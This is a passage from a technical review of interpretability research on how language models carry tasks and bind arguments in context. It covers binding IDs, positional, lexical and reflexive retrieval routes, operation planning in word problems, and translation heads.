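Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, trained a small network that takes the query's state and a summary of the demonstrations and produces the vector to add. Jhingran compared this with a fixed vector trained for each task, which did far better than the usual extracted vectors.

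| Test | Fixed vector (%) | Query-dependent method (%) | Demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classification tasks, Llama-3.1-8B (Kwon and colleagues) | 55.7 | 75.2 | 82.7 |
| Translation, Llama-3.1-8B (Xiong and colleagues) | 53.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Reversing a sequence, same model | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| Removing duplicates, same model | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| Present to past tense, GPT-2-large (Jhingran) | 65 | 82 | 82 |
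| Past to present tense, same model | 62 | 89 | 18 |
| Antonyms, same model | 42 | 30 | 70 |

These methods recover much of what demonstrations provide, but not all of their gain comes from depending on the query. The fixed vector in the first row did worse than giving the model no help, which scored 63.5 per cent. It could hardly have done better, because adding a constant to the final state changes each label's score by the same amount for every query. An ordinary task vector, which Kwon and colleagues added at a layer chosen for each task, reached 70.8 per cent. The gain over that vector is about 4 points, compared with about 20 over the fixed vector in the first row.

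Similarly, Xiong and colleagues changed the model's activity at many more positions than a task vector usually does. With their method, Qwen3-4B reversed 39 per cent of sequences correctly. When they applied it only to the fixed wording around the query, leaving out the query's tokens and the output, accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Reversal therefore requires intervening at the positions of the items.

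The past-to-present result shows that a model may be able to perform an operation even when ten demonstrations fail to convey it. Jhingran's network conveys the operation, but only after training on it. Accuracy was between 0 and 3 per cent on tasks left out of training. On tasks included in training, a summary taken from the wrong task reduced accuracy to 6 per cent or less. The summary therefore selects a task the network has trained on rather than teaching it a new one.

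Jhingran concludes that regular rules can move from the prompt into a vector, while arbitrary pairings such as antonyms have to stay in the prompt. This limit may be specific to GPT-2, since Dong and colleagues got 73 per cent on antonyms in Llama-7B with an ordinary task vector. None of these three experiments mixed the two directions of a task in one prompt, so they do not show whether a query-dependent vector would restore the right letter case.

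### Retrieving a template and refilling its slots

To reverse a list, a model must apply a fixed pattern to items that change with every prompt. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism that keeps the pattern and the items separate. The model retrieves a stored template, or *schema*, and refills its slots with tokens from the prompt, a step called *rebinding*. The paper demonstrates this in *clone-structured causal graphs*, a separate class of sequence model, and not in large language models.

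A graph of this kind has hidden states and two tables, one giving the probability of moving from each state to the next and the other giving the token each state produces. Several states can produce the same token in different contexts, so "bank" can have one state in "river bank" and another in "bank robber". After training on reversed lists, the path through the states encodes the order in which the items should reappear. An item's input and output positions belong to one slot, so both must have the same token. Rebinding changes only the table of tokens.

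Suppose that the prompt is `[P Q R] [R Q P] / [K L M]`, and that the graph never saw any of these letters in training. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Predict the token at each position from all the others.
2. Where a confident prediction is correct, as it is for the brackets, keep the state's token. These states anchor the schema to the prompt.
3. Where a confident prediction is wrong, because the schema still has a token from training where the prompt has "P", mark the state for rebinding.
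4. Update the tokens of the marked states in every schema that could fit, and check which schema now explains the prompt best.
5. Follow that schema to complete the prompt with `[M L K]`.

Retrieval alone fails because the brackets show only that the task is some operation on a list. Reversing the list, moving its last item to the front and moving its first item to the end all fit equally well, and the unfamiliar letters can't help to choose between them. In Swaminathan and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that reversed a list and one that shifted it produced the same distribution over hidden states until the slots were refilled. Refilling them separates the candidates, since the input and the output must agree about what each slot contains:

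| Schema | Slots according to the input | Slots according to the output | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 1 = P, 2 = Q, 3 = R | 1 = P, 2 = Q, 3 = R | Yes |
| Move the last item to the front | 1 = P, 2 = Q, 3 = R | 1 = Q, 2 = P, 3 = R | No |
| Move the first item to the end | 1 = P, 2 = Q, 3 = R | 1 = P, 2 = R, 3 = Q | No |

In this case the graph has to try out argument bindings to identify which task the example demonstrates, so it can't identify the task first.

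Swaminathan and colleagues trained the graphs on 13 list and matrix operations and tested them on prompts made entirely of new items. Graphs with enough states could infer the operation from a single example, usually after one round of updates, while smaller graphs did worse. Another dataset used familiar tokens in its test prompts, so rebinding was unnecessary. Retrieval alone gave the right next token on that dataset at least 95 per cent of the time when the examples were eight or ten tokens long.

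The same procedure can learn a new word. A graph trained on English text was given a sentence about not having found life on other "terras", an invented word. It bound the word to states that had produced "planets", and then filled the gap in "seven other ... also go around the sun" with "terras".

It is a conjecture that transformers work this way. The graph changes some of its weights for each prompt, but a transformer's weights stay fixed, so it would have to refill the slots in its activations. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that a transformer's layers contain templates that combine content with position, and that attention selects which tokens go into them. If so, a task vector taken from other prompts could supply the template but not the current prompt's values. A separate mechanism would have to link those values to their slots. Researchers have looked for one in language models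 in the form of binding IDs, which are internal tags that mark which value belongs to which entity.

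## How a model links values to the things they belong to

When a prompt contains several values of the same kind, a model has to represent which value belongs to what. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model must link Bob to Thailand. The link appears only in the prompt, so the model must hold it in its activations, not its weights. Researchers call Alice and Bob *entities* and the countries their *attributes*. In an instruction to send several files, each file would be an entity and its recipient an attribute. Almost all the evidence on how models form these links comes from tests of open models on artificial lists.

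### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*. Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. If e is the k-th entity and a is the k-th attribute, counting from zero, the states at their positions are:

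```
Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)
```

In each line, f is a vector for the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and b is a vector for the tag. The tag depends on k but not on the content.

If this is right, the states should have two properties. The first, *factorisability*, means that the state at an attribute contains that attribute and its tag, but nothing about the entity it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B by replacing the state at the first country with the state at the first country of another prompt. If the other prompt's first country was Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, and its answers changed this way. When they also replaced the state at "Alice" with the state at the other prompt's first person, the model gave the new answer for that person and scored every city roughly equally for Alice.

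*Position independence* means that the model looks up an attribute by its tag, not its location. LLaMA adds position information in the attention calculation at every layer (rotary position encoding), so an experimenter can make a finished state appear to be elsewhere in the text. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob hardly changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because whichever country seemed to come later scored slightly higher, regardless of whose it was. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a separate bias.

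They also changed the tags alone. They averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between tag 1 and tag 0, then added it to one state and subtracted it from the other.

| Change | Correct about the first person (%) | Correct about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

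Swapping the tags on either the people or the countries causes misbinding, in which the model still names the capital of a country in the prompt but gives it to the wrong person. Swapping both sets of tags restores the correct pairs.

Tags from other tasks also worked. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from prompts with three people and inserted tags estimated from prompts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71 per cent, against 88 per cent with tags from the original task and 33 per cent by chance. However, when the tag vectors for two pairs were close together, LLaMA 13B did little better than chance at telling the pairs apart.

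Models don't always use binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task that listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question, an instruction-trained 13-billion-parameter model combined the letter and the option directly in the state at the end of the option's text. Replacing the state at the end of "Negative" with the one from a prompt that gave the same word a different letter was almost enough to change the answer.

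### Tags that follow the order of mention

A tag seems to consist largely of a position in an order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used prompts that listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They looked for the few directions along which the model's states for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes were arranged along one of these directions in the order the prompt mentioned them.

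They then moved the state of the first box along that direction. After one step, the model tended to answer that Box Z contained the stone; after two steps, the map; and so on down the list. Each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step sometimes left the answer unchanged or skipped an item.

This direction encodes the order in which things appear, not how far into the text they are or whether a relation connects them. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, every token's position changed but the order didn't, and the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The direction also tracked order when the text didn't link the items, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E".

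An order-based tag is compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved states that the model had already computed. If the model assigns tags as it reads, moving a state afterwards would not change its tag. If tags lie roughly along a line, neighbouring items have the most similar tags and are the easiest to confuse.

### Three ways to retrieve a value

Order works well for two or three pairs, but poorly in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models supplement it with two other routes. To separate them, they wrote pairs of prompts in which each route leads to a different answer:

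```
Original:  Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea.
           What does Tim love?

Source:    Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea.
           What does Ann love?
```

They ran the model on the source prompt, took the residual stream at the last position just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the original prompt.

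| Route | What the patched state contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place of the queried pair (second) | jam |
| Lexical | the queried word ("Ann") | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | tea |

The reflexive route exists because information in these models moves only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can include "Tim", so a model asked what Tim loves can search for a state that includes "Tim". But the state at "Tim" can't include "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", retrieves the pointer when it reads the question, and uses it to find "Tim". If a user names a file before its recipient, an agent that has written the file's name and needs the recipient is in the first situation, while one that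 has written the recipient and needs the file is in the second.

A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would give the same result in this test, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt's answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. If the patch had contained the answer itself, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. The model did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

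They also blocked attention in the small model Gemma 2 2B. When the answer came after the queried word in its pair, accuracy was still 90 per cent with the word in the question blocked from attending to any listed item. When the answer came before the queried word, blocking attention from the word in the question to only its earlier occurrence and the token after it cut accuracy to 6 per cent. The lexical route can start from the question alone, but the reflexive route has to get its pointer from the list.

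How much each route influences the answer depends on the item's position in the list. With 20 groups of items, the positional route determined nearly all the answers at the beginning and end, but only about 20 per cent in the middle. The other routes had more influence there, mainly the reflexive route when the wanted item came first in its group and the lexical route when it came last. Many of the remaining answers were items close to the position that the positional route indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks. The middle became less reliable as they increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, even when filler kept the prompts the same length.

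They summarised the routes in a formula for the score of each item i:

```
score(i) = w_pos × (bell curve centred on the item the positional route indicates)
         + w_lex, if the lexical route indicates i
         + w_ref, if the reflexive route indicates i
```

The width of the bell curve and the lexical and reflexive weights all depend on list position. Fitted to Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, the formula matched the model's distribution over possible answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For three other pairings of model and task, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.95. A version with only an exact positional route scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. Keeping all three routes but replacing the bell curve with one exact position gave 0.85, so the bell curve improves the fit. These figures measure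 how well the formula predicts the effects of patching, not the percentage of a model's ordinary answers it predicts.

The balance also depends on the model's design. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional route had the largest share of answers in all 13 models with standard rotary encoding, while the lexical or reflexive route had the largest share in the nine models that handle position differently in different layers. The positional share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 per cent in Gemma 4 2B.

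Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained identically except for how they handle attention and position. Restricting half the layers to nearby text did not reduce positional retrieval. Also removing the position encoding from the other, long-range layers cut the ratio of positional answers to the other two kinds from 0.30 to 0.14. Models with both changes were better at collecting several relevant items from a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart. Relying less on order might therefore make a model less likely to confuse neighbouring items but more likely to confuse similar names, such as Ana Lopes and Ana Lima.

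A user may also change a value partway through a prompt, and the model then has to replace the link between an entity and its old value. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traced this replacement to a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models. These heads pass on the updated link, which the model uses when a question mentions the entity.

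### Two bindings at one word

The state at one token can contain information about more than one entity. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two entities each had their own colours, and a probe at the first entity's token could read the second entity's colours almost as well as the first's. This is consistent with the model rereading a link from its source when a question requires it, instead of keeping a separate record for each entity.

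Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied which of this information Qwen3-32B uses. They call the representations "slots", which are different from the slots of a task. In lists of characters, the tokens that describe one character also represent the previous character's trait, in directions largely separate from those for the current character. Patching the previous character's representation affected answers to "Who came after Alice?" A probe can read the trait from that representation, but patching it had virtually no effect on whether the model said that someone in the list was tall, or on which name it gave for the tall character.

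If models make so little use of a second entity's information at a token, they should have trouble with a sentence that links two people to the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with 100 sets of sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." For each set, they asked all four questions, such as what Alice prepares. The model had to answer immediately, and guessing between the two objects would be right 50 per cent of the time.

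| Condition | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. | Qwen3-32B was barely above chance; larger open models were often wrong; Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently right |
| Separate sentences | Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food. | Most models were almost perfect |
| Object first | Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob. | Models did much better than with the shared object |

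The larger open models included Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. Within each family, the more capable model always did better. Even a score of 75 per cent would not show that a model understood the sentences, because it could reach that score by linking only one person to each object and guessing the other half of the answers.

The controls make a general weakness in grammar or memory a less likely explanation. The object-first sentences also have two people and one object, but each person's name comes after the object, so the model can store each link at a different name. It is unclear how the two strongest models succeed, but they might keep both links at one token or store the second at the next token. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that a model that reasons in writing can restate the sentence as two, so the weakness matters most when a model answers or acts immediately.

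### Why training produces binding

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the networks could not memorise which attribute went with which entity. They then intervened on the binding IDs and measured the *flip rate*, which is how often the answer switched to the other entity's attribute. A high rate indicates that the network relies on these abstract tags.

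The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 per cent with all the larger vocabularies. It also fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. The type of network made no difference, since a transformer and a simpler network without attention both reached 100 per cent. So attention is not necessary for binding IDs to emerge, although a transformer's position encoding affects how it retrieves a value.

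In a related task, networks had to infer whether a sequence followed the pattern ABA or ABB and continue a new sequence in the same way. When each token had a fixed role in training, the flip rate was close to zero, yet the networks were almost perfectly accurate on new sequences that kept those roles. High accuracy on familiar kinds of input is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to bind. Some networks with small vocabularies did develop the abstract mechanism, but only when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

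If an agent's training examples always used the same few names as recipients, it might similarly learn to pick those names rather than find the recipient in the instruction. This is a conjecture, since Li and Webb's networks were small and their binding task had only two pairs. They also say it is unclear how these dynamics work in large models with much more varied training.

### Errors to expect in a long instruction

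Models can also retrieve only a limited number of links reliably. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave open models lists that linked entities to one-word tasks. For each model, they recorded the shortest list at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score on a single pair. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. More parameters didn't always help. Models in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable, so these numbers probably don't apply to them.

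Suppose a user asks an agent to send 20 files, each to a different person, and to arrange for two people to handle a contract. None of these experiments used such an instruction, but their results suggest where errors are likely.

| Part of the instruction | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth of 20 files and its recipient | The file goes to the ninth or eleventh person | The positional signal is blurred in the middle of a list |
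| One file for Ana Lopes and another for Ana Lima | The two recipients are exchanged | Retrieval by content has trouble with similar keys |
| "Ana reviews and Ben signs the contract" | The agent asks Ben to review it | Both links meet at "contract" |

By the same reasoning, the first and last files are the safest. But most of the evidence for confusion between neighbours comes from patched runs, in which researchers deliberately made the routes conflict. In an ordinary prompt, all three should indicate the same recipient, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them indicate the same item in Gemma 2 2B, the model consistently chose it. Neighbour errors should therefore be most common where the lexical and reflexive signals are weak.

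Long stretches of text between the items may create that situation. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 10,000 tokens of filler to a list, the lexical route weakened in Gemma 2 2B and the positional route became less precise. Almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first item. If the 20 files were spread through a long document, the early files after the first might be at greater risk than those in the middle.

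The contract example is easier to fix. The user can write "Ana reviews the contract. Ben signs the contract." Most of the models Bogdan and Lindsey tested handled separate sentences of this form almost perfectly.

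## Do separate parts of the network handle task and argument?

A *double dissociation* is standard evidence that two abilities are separate. One intervention changes ability A but not B, and another changes B but not A. In neuropsychology, where the term comes from, damage to one area of the brain can leave a patient unable to speak fluently but still able to understand speech, while damage to another area can do the reverse. Either patient alone would be weaker evidence, because one ability might be easier and so survive more damage. In a language model, we would want one intervention that changes only the task, turning "translate this note into Portuguese" into "summarise it in Portuguese", and another that changes only the argument, turning the original request into "translate it into Spanish".

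### Moving a task and moving a pairing

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, reports that in-context learning shows a double dissociation between task schema and binding. A *task schema* is the type of task, such as matching names with sports. A *binding* is one specific pairing from the demonstrations, such as Tim with basketball. The experiments cover nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Eight are transformers, and the ninth, Mamba, has no attention.

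Kim used the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each position separately, to move the task from one prompt to another. Kim gave a model four demonstrations that pair names with foods and recorded the output of a late MLP at the last position. Kim then substituted that output for the corresponding one in a prompt that pairs names with sports. The total probability of food words rose in every trial.

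To move a pairing, Kim copied the whole residual stream from the last position of a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into a prompt that pairs him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" 62 per cent of the time.

Kim also measured how much of the demonstrations' effect on the output remained after an MLP patch. Averaged over the eight transformers, 113.8 per cent remained when the patch came from another prompt with the same type of task, and 0.9 per cent when it came from a different type. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because a patch can strengthen the effect. Individual models ranged from 89 to 149 per cent with the same type, and none exceeded 9 per cent with a different type. Mamba showed a similar contrast in its late layers.

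### What the experiments leave out

A double dissociation requires four results, because each intervention has to change one thing and leave the other alone. Kim reports two of them.

| Patch | Change in the type of answer | Change in the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP output, from a food prompt to a sport prompt | In 100% of trials | Not reported |
| Residual stream, from Tim–basketball to Tim–tennis | None possible, since both prompts ask for a sport | In 62% of trials |

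The residual stream patch replaces everything at that position, including whatever the model represents about the task, so if the source prompt had paired Tim with pizza, the patch would probably have changed the type of answer too.

Kim's patch also comes very late, at layer 22 of the 24 in the small model OPT-1.3B, when the answer may be nearly complete. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched the last position of Pythia-2.8B at every layer. When they patched after layer 27 of 32, the model gave the other prompt's answer, with more than 80 per cent of the usual probability. Kim's patch may likewise have copied "basketball" as a finished answer, in which case it reveals little about how the model linked basketball to Tim.

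The MLP result is also ambiguous, because late MLPs may represent what kind of word should come next rather than which operation to perform, much as task recognition heads favour the set of possible labels. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly found that MLPs raise the scores of many answers of the right type in factual recall. Function vectors work best much earlier. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the best layer for adding a function vector came a median of 12 layers before the answer could be read from the model's internal state. So the late MLPs probably hold a result of task identification that happened earlier.

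The two success rates also do not show that a task is easier to move than a pairing, because they measure success differently. The 100 per cent figure counts shifts in probability towards food words, and Kim elsewhere treats a rise of 10 percentage points as a successful transfer. A trial could meet that standard even if the model's top answer was still a sport. The 62 per cent figure counts only trials in which the exact word was the top answer. Kim's layer numbers for this comparison are those of OPT-1.3B, so both rates may describe one model rather than nine.

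Kim's explanation of the failures is based on 11 errors in 24 samples, also from OPT-1.3B. In eight of the errors, the model gave the answer from another demonstration, which is misbinding in the narrow sense. Kim attributes these to "recency bias", but the definition counts an answer copied from any other demonstration, however early it came. None of the 11 errors matched what the model would have said without demonstrations, and Kim concludes that prior knowledge does not compete directly with the prompt. Eleven errors are too few to support this conclusion, because even if prior knowledge caused one failure in five, a sample of that size would contain no such errors about 9 per cent of the time.

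Kim gives contradictory figures on whether strong prior knowledge helps or hinders binding. In a comparison of ways to measure prior knowledge, binding succeeds 83.3 per cent of the time when that knowledge is strong and 41.7 per cent when it is weak. In an example about content moderation, these figures are reversed. Prior knowledge might well help when the demonstrations agree with it and hinder when they contradict it, but Kim doesn't separate those cases, so neither figure is usable.

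The evidence still indicates that late MLP outputs contain transferable information about the type of task. The contrast between same-type and different-type patches is large in all eight transformers. In a further test, Llama-2-7B gave the right sound for an animal only 0.32 per cent probability without demonstrations. Adding a vector from a prompt that demonstrated the task raised this to 68.5 per cent, while a random vector of the same size raised it to only 2.4 per cent. But the experiments don't show that the pairing is somewhere else.

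### Choosing the operation and inserting the numbers

Arithmetic word problems make a better test because an experimenter can change the operation and the numbers independently. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, using short problems that Llama-3 8B had to answer without written reasoning. In one example, they took the model's state at the last position of a problem requiring 5 + 3 and patched it into a problem requiring 11 − 7.

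| Layer patched | Answer that the patch favoured | What the patch carried |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | 18, from 11 + 7 | The operation |
| 15–16 | 8, from 5 + 3 | The operation and, increasingly, the numbers |
| 18 | 8 | The result of the calculation |

At layers 13 and 14, the model applied one problem's operation to the other's numbers. Cheng and colleagues got the same effect using problems written with letters. A state from a problem whose answer was x − y made the model subtract in a problem that required 5 + 3, even though the first problem contained no numbers to copy.

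Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended this to longer problems and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Qu and Gomes divide the solution into four stages:

| Stage | What the model represents by the end | Final layer |
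|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | The quantities and how they relate, without the story | 22 |
| Operation planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | 18 | 80 |

Operation planning corresponds roughly to task identification and operand binding to argument binding. Probes at the last position support three of the boundaries. Words such as "Janet" and "ducks" stopped being detectable at layer 22, the numbers became detectable at layer 40, and the answer was clearest at layer 80. A plan has no single correct form to train a probe on, so the evidence for layer 36 comes mainly from patching. Qu and Gomes used two kinds of matched pairs:

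- **Different operations, same numbers.** One problem has an extra clause that requires one more calculation. Its partner has a clause of the same length that requires none. The story and the values to be used are otherwise the same.
- **Different numbers, same operations.** Both problems come from one template, so they differ only in their values.

For each pair, they replaced the states at every position in one question with those from the other, one layer at a time, and let the model write out its reasoning. An effect of 1 means the model's probability for the original answer changed to what it would be on the other problem, and 0 means it didn't change. The patch can work only while later positions still have to read the information from the question, so the effect falls at roughly the layer where the model has finished collecting it.

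They also patched only the last position. For the operations, they supplied written reasoning that omitted the extra calculation and measured whether the patch made the model ready to stop and answer. For the numbers, they had the model answer directly.

| Position patched | Effect for different operations | Effect for different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 1.00 before layer 22, 0.21 by layer 36 | 0.62 at layer 39, 0.26 at layer 40 |
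| The last position | 0.08 at layer 30, 0.88 at layer 36 | 0.12 at layer 39, 0.48 at layer 40 |

Just before layer 40, patching the question still changes the numbers but has little effect on the operations, while patching the last position does the reverse. These results come much closer to a double dissociation than Kim's. The separation is between stages of processing, since both interventions replace the whole residual stream and differ only in position. By layer 36 the model has moved the plan to the last position, and at layer 40 attention brings in the numbers.

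The figures for the last position aren't strictly comparable because they come from different prompts and measures. The direct answers also cover an unusual subset, since the patching used only problems that the model solved. Llama-3.3-70B solved 24 per cent of the basic problems without written reasoning, compared with 95 per cent with it.

Qu and Gomes then tested whether particular attention heads do the planning. They removed 297 heads from layers 23 to 36, chosen for their response to irrelevant clauses, and accuracy on problems the model normally solved fell from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98 per cent. One problem asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a 42-mile city if it covers every 3 miles in 398 minutes. Without the planning heads, the model answered 398 without multiplying. When the random heads were removed instead, it chose the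 right operations but slightly miscalculated, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572. Two annotators who didn't know which heads were missing classified a sample of 60 failures from each group. They attributed 91 per cent of the failures without the planning heads to wrong or missing operations, compared with 10 per cent of those without the random heads.

This is still a single dissociation, because Qu and Gomes didn't remove heads around layer 40 to see whether the model would keep the plan and insert the wrong numbers. In addition, the random heads came from other layers, so the comparison can't show whether the chosen heads matter more than other heads in the same layers.

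The stages also matter for diagnosing errors, because a wrong value in an output can result from a mistake about the task. An irrelevant clause containing a number cut accuracy from 95 to 78 per cent. If the model uses that number, the mistake looks like a wrong argument, but the model had already set up a calculation that included the irrelevant value. When Qu and Gomes patched in the question from a version with a harmless clause, this restored the right answer in early layers but hardly at all by layer 36, before the model inserts the numbers.

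### Different information, different times or different parts

The evidence best supports separability in the sense that a state can carry the task without its argument. The states that Cheng and colleagues moved at layers 13 and 14 contained an operation without its numbers. Variengien and Winsor similarly found states that carried a request for the city in a story but not the city itself. They took the last-position state from a prompt that asked for the city in one story and patched it into a prompt with a different story. At layers 15 and 16 of Pythia-2.8B, this made the model name the second story's city as accurately as if the prompt had asked for it. Across 18 models and 15 tasks, patching gave the answer at least 70 per cent of its usual probability in 98 of the 106 pairings of model and task.

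There is also good evidence that models handle task and argument at different layers, at least when they have to infer the operation from a story. In Qu and Gomes's replications, planning ended at layer 27 and binding at layer 32 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. In Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 48, they ended at layers 31 and 37. The gap may be smaller when the prompt states the operation outright. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) changed either the operator or one number in sums such as "78 + 62" and attributed the transfer of both to attention in layers 12 to 19.

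The order also depends on whether one means choosing an operation or carrying it out. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 small had to name a country's capital. The country became noticeable at the last position in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. The argument came before the function here, but applying the function means carrying out the task, which also comes after binding in word problems.

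The evidence that separate parts of the network handle task and argument is the weakest. Even a complete double dissociation would not establish that they do. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used artificial neural networks to argue that selective damage can produce a double dissociation without a dedicated module for each ability. Chater also concludes that a double dissociation cannot by itself reveal modules, although it can rule out theories that fail to reproduce it.

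Individual heads specialise to some extent. In translation, too, there are candidate heads for the target language and for translation itself. But the division is incomplete. For prompts that ask which sport a person plays, *Summing Up the Facts* identified heads that attend mainly to the person, heads that attend mainly to the relation, and mixed heads that attend to both and combine the two roles.

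The heads involved can also change with the argument's value. Variengien and Winsor found a head in Pythia-2.8B that helped retrieve a story's city when the city was Cusco, but contributed little for other cities. The model retrieved the answer at similar layers each time, but with different components. The heads that bind one recipient or target language therefore may not bind another.

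## Translating into the wrong language

Researchers have probably studied the output language more closely than any other argument. Software can check it, and it can change while the meaning stays the same. Researchers can also use it to test whether the same attention heads handle every value of an argument. The head that Variengien and Winsor found for the city of Cusco did not.

### Finding language heads and translation heads

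Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, divide translation into two jobs: writing in the target language and preserving the meaning of the source sentence. They looked for the heads behind each job in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their fullest results are for Gemma 3 12B on 20 directions, into and out of English for ten languages from French to Wolof. For English to French, the method works like this:

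1. Write a clean prompt with five English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English sentence. Give no instruction.
2. Make a copy that scrambles the target language. Replace each French translation with a correct translation into some other language, such as Hindi or Russian.
3. Make another copy that scrambles the meaning. Replace each French translation with an unrelated French sentence.
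4. For each copy, find the token of the sixth translation at which the clean and corrupted prompts lead to the most different predictions.
5. At that token, substitute one head's average output on clean prompts for its output on the corrupted prompt. The rise in the log probability of the right token is that head's score.

Step 4 is necessary because a sentence has many tokens, and most of them reveal little. After half a French sentence, a model will probably continue in French whatever the demonstrations were. Lasnier and colleagues measure the difference with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

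```
D(i) = KL( P(next token | clean prompt, first i tokens of translation)
           ‖ P(next token | corrupted prompt, same i tokens) )

chosen position = the i with the largest D(i)
```

The choice mattered little in the larger models. In Gemma 3 4B, using the first token identified the same top two heads for language.

In each direction, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. So the model does not seem to have separate heads for French and Arabic.

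To see whether the two jobs use different heads, Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5 per cent of heads for language with the top 5 per cent for meaning. The Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.13, which means about 23 per cent of each list also appears on the other. Two random lists of this size would share about 5 per cent of their heads, so the sets are mostly distinct but not independent.

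### Adding and removing their outputs

Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma 3 12B an English sentence with no instruction, demonstrations or mention of a language. At each generation step, they added the average outputs of the top 1 per cent of language heads and the top 1 per cent of translation heads. The model translated about as well as it did when told to translate. It averaged 34.9 for translation out of English on BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. With five demonstrations it averaged 37.5, although that average appears to include translation into English.

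With only one kind of head, average quality was poor. These are the published examples for English to French:

| Subject of the English sentence | Translation heads only | Language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| A naval blockade of Germany | Correct, in French | "Vrai" ("True") |
| A pledge by Hu to cut emissions | Right meaning, in Chinese | Correct, in French |
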